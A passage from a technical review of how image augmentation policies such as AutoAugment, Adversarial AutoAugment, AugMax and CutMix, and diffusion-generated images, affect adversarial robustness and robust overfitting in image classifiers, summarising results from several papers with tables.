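The third set helps the smaller networks a little and B7 not at all, the same pattern as for adversarial images. Rotated and sheared images do seem to have somewhat different statistics, but separating them helps much less than separating the adversarial images, which added 0.9 points in B0. The new version also trains on images without AutoAugment, which the default version does not, and this may explain part of the gain.

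### Gradient attacks on models trained only with augmentation

Augmentation policies don't search for the changes that harm the model most, so they would probably offer little protection against gradient attacks. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) tested a range of augmentations without adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%, and attacked the trained networks with PGD at 1/255 in the l∞ norm or 0.1 in the l2 norm.

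| Augmentation used alone | Robustness compared with no augmentation |
|---|---|
| Rotation, colour changes and flips | much better |
| Images from a diffusion model | about the same or slightly better |
| Cutout | slightly worse |
| MixUp | much worse |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | much worse |
| Manifold MixUp, which blends inner activations | much worse |

Earlier papers had reported that MixUp and CutMix improve robustness, but had always combined them with ordinary operations such as rotations and flips. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that networks trained with these combinations are more robust than networks trained without augmentation, but attribute the improvement to the ordinary operations. Networks also became less robust as MixUp or CutMix altered a larger share of the images.

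Ordinary operations improve robustness, but only modestly in absolute terms. The test budgets were an eighth and a fifth of the usual ones for CIFAR-10, chosen to be just large enough to reveal differences, yet the best networks misclassified roughly half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Part of the improvement reflects better classification in general.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also applied random perturbations of the same size as the attack to the images. On CIFAR-10, these changed the networks' predictions in only about 0.3% to 1% of cases, although the attack made the networks fail on most images. The augmentations that made predictions less stable under random perturbations also tended to make the networks more vulnerable to PGD.

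To explain the differences, the researchers compared augmented images with two altered versions of the dataset, one that keeps the features a robust network uses and one that keeps the fragile features an ordinary network uses. MixUp and CutMix images had their nearest neighbour in the fragile set most often, and rotated or recoloured images did so least often. This fits the robustness results, but it is only a correlation across a few methods and depends on the network used to measure the distances.

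The study did not include AutoAugment, RandAugment, TrivialAugment or AugMix. These policies combine the kinds of operation that helped, so they may well improve robustness at tiny budgets too. There is little sign that they protect networks at larger budgets. In the tests of the Universal Adversarial Augmenter, a CIFAR-10 network trained with RandAugment alone kept 6.4% accuracy under FGSM, which is about the accuracy Teymourian and colleagues measured for ordinary training at 8/255.

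Using a variety of augmentation operations can have a larger effect when training also includes attacks. In adversarial training on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel, *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found that almost no single operation improved robustness, but robustness rose steadily as RandAugment drew on more operations.

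## Combining policies with adversarial search and adversarial training

Augmentation policies can be combined with adversarial training in two ways. The first is to search for ordinary operations that raise the model's loss. An attacker who may only rotate an image can try every angle, but a policy that chains several operations has too many combinations to test them all, so finding the most harmful ones requires a more efficient search. The second is to alter the image with a random policy and then perturb the result with PGD.

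### Adversarial AutoAugment

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, trained a policy network alongside the image classifier. Like AutoAugment's controller, it proposes policies of five sub-policies with two operations each. But its reward is the classifier's training loss, where AutoAugment uses accuracy on held-out images. Each epoch works as follows:

1. The policy network draws eight policies.
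2. Every batch of images goes through all eight, and the classifier trains on the eight altered copies together.
3. The method averages the classifier's loss under each policy and rescales the eight averages relative to one another.
4. An update to the policy network makes the policies with high losses more likely in the next epoch.

The last step cannot follow the gradient as PGD does. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change, and there is no slight change that leads from a rotation to a colour inversion. The gradient of the loss therefore stops at the altered image and never reaches the policy network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use REINFORCE instead, a reinforcement learning rule that needs only the rescaled loss Lₘ of each policy and the probability pₘ with which the network proposed it. The policy network's parameters move in the direction

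(1/8) Σ Lₘ ∇ log pₘ

Each policy applies to the whole training set for an epoch, and each image gets one of its sub-policies at random. The search therefore looks for operations that are hard on average, whereas PGD looks for the worst change to each image.

The test errors on clean images were:

| Network and dataset | Crops and flips | AutoAugment | Adversarial AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
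| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 17.1% | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.7% | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 21.5% | 20.0% | 18.7% |

Part of the gain comes from training on eight copies of every image. For ResNet-50, eight copies with ordinary crops and flips, together with a smoother learning-rate schedule, lowered the error from 23.7% to 22.7%. Random policies lowered it to 21.7%, which is better than AutoAugment. The learned policies lowered it to 20.6%, so the search accounts for about a third of the total improvement.

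The eight copies also increase the time needed to train ResNet-50 from 160 to 1,280 GPU hours. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe this as one-twelfth of the computation AutoAugment requires, but their comparison includes AutoAugment's 15,000-hour search, which developers who use its published policy don't have to repeat.

### Is the search really adversarial?

In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021), Blaas, Suau and colleagues noted that Adversarial AutoAugment was the only method they knew of that clearly beat RandAugment, but they doubted that harder images were the reason. The average loss over several policies can't exceed the loss of the hardest one, so a policy network that maximised the loss would converge to a single policy.

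After each epoch, one experiment measured every policy's average loss on the whole training set and picked the policy with the highest loss. With a wide ResNet, this lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points on CIFAR-100, compared with training on Cutout alone. Random policies raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100.

The exact search also chose quite different operations from the policy network of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Rotation, inversion and brightness made up more than half of the search's choices, and 77% of its magnitudes came from the top fifth of the range. The network's policies were much closer to random ones than to this worst case. It used all operations about equally often, and fewer than 30% of its magnitudes came from the top fifth, where random choice would give 20%.

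Blaas and colleagues then tried schedules that mix hard and easy policies, using two altered copies of each image. The gains in accuracy over Cutout were:

| Choice of policies | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| One hard and one easy throughout | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Easy at first, one hard from epoch 100 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Easy, then hard, then easy again | +0.9 | +1.2 |

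None of these schedules clearly beats random choice, and on CIFAR-100 all of them do worse.

These experiments are good evidence that fully maximising the loss over ordinary operations harms clean accuracy. They are weaker evidence that learned policies are no better than random ones, because Blaas and colleagues did not rerun Adversarial AutoAugment and used at most two copies per image. With eight copies on ImageNet, the learned policies beat random ones by one percentage point. Blaas and colleagues suggest that this gain comes from the policy network's randomness and a mild rise in difficulty during training, but their schedules did not reproduce the gain.

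One result from the original study supports them. A ResNet-200 trained with policies recorded during a ResNet-50's training reached an error of 19.1%, compared with 18.7% for policies learned on the ResNet-200 itself and 20.0% for AutoAugment. The transferred policies kept most of their benefit, whereas pixel perturbations lose most of their effect when they come from another network. The policies' value therefore can't depend much on the weaknesses of the particular model in training.

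A better search may matter more when the training data are poisoned. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) uses versions of CIFAR-10 altered to stop models from learning anything useful. With the same set of policies and search budget, a gradient-based search found more effective adversarial policies than random search. Such alterations usually add a false pattern that is easy to learn and that ordinary training images don't contain. The operations that raise the loss are therefore probably the ones that destroy this pattern.

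### AugMax

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, made only the last step of a policy adversarial. As in AugMix, three chains of random operations turn an image x into three altered versions c₁, c₂ and c₃. The training image is a blend of all four:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃)

AugMix draws the proportion m and the weights w at random, whereas AugMax searches for the values that maximise the loss L(θ, x′, y), with m between 0 and 1 and the weights non-negative and summing to 1. The blend changes smoothly with m and w, so the search can follow the gradient with respect to them, even though gradients cannot pass through the operations. The search takes up to ten steps, or five on ImageNet.

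The limits on m and w replace the perturbation budget. Each pixel value of x′ lies between the lowest and highest values at that point in the four images. If a pixel value is 100 in the original and 180, 90 and 40 after the three chains, the blend can take any value from 40 to 180, which is up to 80 levels from the original. A PGD attack with a budget that large could destroy the image. But AugMax has only three free numbers, which apply to all pixels at once, so it can't build up a pattern pixel by pixel.

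How much an image can change depends on the randomly drawn operations and magnitudes, so the limit differs from image to image. The most extreme result is a single chain of operations at full weight, which a policy without blending could also produce by chance. The label is therefore about as likely to remain correct as under other policies with the same operations, but less likely than under AugMix, which usually keeps a random share of the original image.

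AugMax images differ from clean images and vary a lot among themselves, so Wang, Xiao and colleagues extended AdvProp's separate normalisation. In each normalisation layer, half of the channels use separate batch statistics for clean and AugMax images. The other half use instance normalisation, which rescales each image by its own average and spread.

Accuracy on corrupted images rose in every comparison with AugMix, though only slightly on ImageNet-C:

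| Network | Test set | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10-C | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| ResNeXt-29 | CIFAR-10-C | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| ResNeXt-29 | CIFAR-100-C | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-C | 34.6% | 35.0% |

Nearly half of AugMax's improvement over AugMix may come from the new normalisation. In a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reached 89.0% with ordinary normalisation and 89.7% with the new kind, while AugMax reached 90.7%. AugMax also helped against an attack that tries ten rotations and shifts of each CIFAR-10 image and keeps the worst. Under this attack, the ResNeXt's accuracy was 63.2% with AugMax, 54.3% with AugMix and 30.3% with ordinary training.

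Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tested what happens when the search controls more of the process. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| What the search controls | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| The blend (AugMax) | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| The magnitudes of the operations | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| Both | 56.6% | 38.7% |

When the search controls both, accuracy on corrupted images is ten points lower than with ordinary training (48.5%). Blaas and colleagues also found that a full worst-case search over operations does harm. A limited search on top of random operations can help, and it only doubled the time per epoch on ImageNet compared with ordinary training, whereas PGD training took fourteen times as long.

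### Robust overfitting

Adversarial AutoAugment and AugMax do not train on pixel perturbations, so they do not defend against PGD. To defend against it, developers combine augmentation policies with adversarial training, where the policies mainly help prevent robust overfitting.

Rice, Wong and Kolter described this problem in 2020. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images rises at first, then falls, usually soon after the learning rate drops, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, give a typical example from CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A wide ResNet was at its best after 91 of 400 epochs, with 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. By the last epoch this had fallen to 45.3%, while clean accuracy had fallen by only two points. The gap between robust accuracy on training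 and test images was by then almost 60 points.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared l∞ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found that robust overfitting was fairly mild at 2/255 and worse at larger budgets.

Researchers still debate the cause, but many believe the training set is too small. An adversarially trained network has to fit a whole region around each image, which takes more examples than fitting single points. PGD computes new perturbations at every step, but the regions stay centred on the same 50,000 images and their crops and flips, and a large network can memorise them. A policy that rotates or recolours the images before PGD perturbs them moves the centres of these regions, which gives the network more to learn and makes memorising less useful.

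The usual remedy is early stopping, which uses the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues also tried augmentations such as Cutout and MixUp. These slowed the fall in robust accuracy, but the best network was no better than with early stopping alone. Two other groups found the same.

*AROID* (2023), a method that learns a policy during adversarial training, is based on a distinction between the variety and the hardness of images, which may explain such failures. According to the paper, variety enlarges the effective training set, while harder images are more difficult to memorise. If the images become too hard for the network to fit, both clean and robust accuracy fall even though overfitting decreases. Because adversarial training is already hard, images can become only a little harder before this happens.

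### Augmentation with averaged weights

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation does help if the final network is an average over many training steps. After each step, they updated a second set of parameters θ′:

θ′ ← 0.999 · θ′ + 0.001 · θ

They tested the network with θ′, an average that mostly reflects the weights from the last thousand or so steps, or about ten epochs in their experiments. This average acts like a vote among the networks from those steps, and it works best when they are equally good but make different mistakes. With ordinary crops, robust overfitting makes the later networks worse, which also makes the average worse. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level after the learning rate dropped. Three networks from one such run had almost the same accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each misclassified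 about 890 that the other two got right.

Rebuffi and colleagues apply the augmentation before the attack, because pasting or cutting afterwards would destroy part of the perturbation. The perturbation budget stays at 8/255 but limits the distance from the augmented image instead of the original.

They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and averaged weights, and tested it with AutoAttack and one further attack:

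| Augmentation, in addition to crops | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 54.4% |
| RandAugment | 86.7% | 55.5% |
| AutoAugment | 86.5% | 55.7% |
| RandAugment without three harmful operations | 86.3% | 56.5% |
| CutMix | 86.2% | 57.5% |

Combining CutMix with the reduced RandAugment gave 58.1%. A larger network reached 60.07% with CutMix, the best result at the time without outside data, and 57.2% with crops only. Gains were smaller on SVHN, where pasting part of one picture into another works badly because each picture contains several digits.

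Methods that cut or paste rectangles did better than MixUp, which blends whole images. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that robust networks need intact edges and textures, which pasting preserves within each part of the picture but blending disturbs everywhere. The three operations they removed from RandAugment also change fine detail or colour across the whole image. When each was used alone, inversion lowered robust accuracy by up to 6.8 points compared with the median operation, posterisation by up to 4.2, and solarisation, which inverts only the bright pixels, by up to 2.2.

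Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, newer augmentations such as CutMix improve robustness only when combined with classical operations such as flips and rotations, and reduce it when used alone. CutMix may have a different role in adversarial training, where PGD already reduces the network's use of fragile features and CutMix is needed only to prevent memorisation.

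The results for searched and random policies are less settled. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the same study, AutoAugment and RandAugment lowered robust accuracy. Both were developed to improve clean accuracy, and their effect in adversarial training seems to depend on implementation details.

*Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) later showed that augmentation alone, without averaging, can raise both clean and robust accuracy if its variety and difficulty are right. More variety generally improved both measures. Greater difficulty improved robustness up to a point but lowered clean accuracy.

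### Single operations and larger pools

Two studies tested the effect of variety by restricting RandAugment to one operation at a time. One of the two, *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024), used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Only contrast changes improved robustness on their own. Solarisation and two operations that adjust the distribution of brightness clearly reduced robustness when used alone, but including these three in the full pool still helped.

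*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* found the same pattern as its pool grew from 2 to 11 operations. Rotation was the only operation that improved robustness by itself, and the gain was slight. The full pool raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255 by 2 to 37 points for all six specialised networks on all four scenes. CutMix, MixUp and AugMix gave unsatisfactory results on these images, which the study attributes to a loss of spatial continuity, so the advantage of CutMix on CIFAR-10 does not extend to every kind of image.

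Variety is a plausible explanation for both results, but a larger pool also reduces the mismatch between training and test images. With a pool of one, every training image undergoes the same operation, so the network rarely sees images like the unaltered ones in the test.

### Generated training images

Policies can add only limited variety, because an altered photograph still resembles the original. Rebuffi and colleagues measured this by taking 10,000 images from each source and finding the most similar other image by LPIPS. Some were closest to another image from their own source, and the rest to an image in the CIFAR-10 training or test set:

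| Source | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image |
|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.9% | 0.3% |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% |
| Diffusion model | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Photographs from another collection | 30.1% | 29.2% |

Images from the diffusion model are about as close to the test set as to the training set, although the model learned only from the training images. Adding a million of these generated images raised the larger network's robust accuracy to 63.6%, and also using CutMix raised it to 64.2%.

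Wang, Pang and colleagues repeated this with a newer diffusion model. They kept the number of training steps per epoch constant, so the extra images did not lengthen training. The smaller wide ResNet had these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
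| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 images. With 50 million images and longer training, the larger network reached 70.69%. Image quality also matters. A million images gave only 57.8% when the diffusion model took 5 steps to generate each one instead of 20.

With a million generated images, augmentation policies no longer helped. Crops and flips gave 63.35%, while Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment and a policy that Li and Spratling designed for adversarial training each gave between 62.8% and 63.3%. The generated images apparently supply the variety that policies would otherwise add.

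This may not hold for larger networks. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments with 500,000 extra real photographs, CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by one point but raised the larger one's by 0.7 points. Wang, Pang and colleagues compared policies only on the smaller network.

Generated images have since become standard in this research. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) also trains on a million images from the older type of diffusion model, but changes the training method instead of the images. On CIFAR-100, its wide ResNet reached 36.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 31.0% for an earlier method. Wang, Pang and colleagues had used a network of the same size and reached 35.7% with a million images from the newer model and 38.8% with 50 million. Better training methods and better images can bring similar gains, but neither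 study tested the two together.
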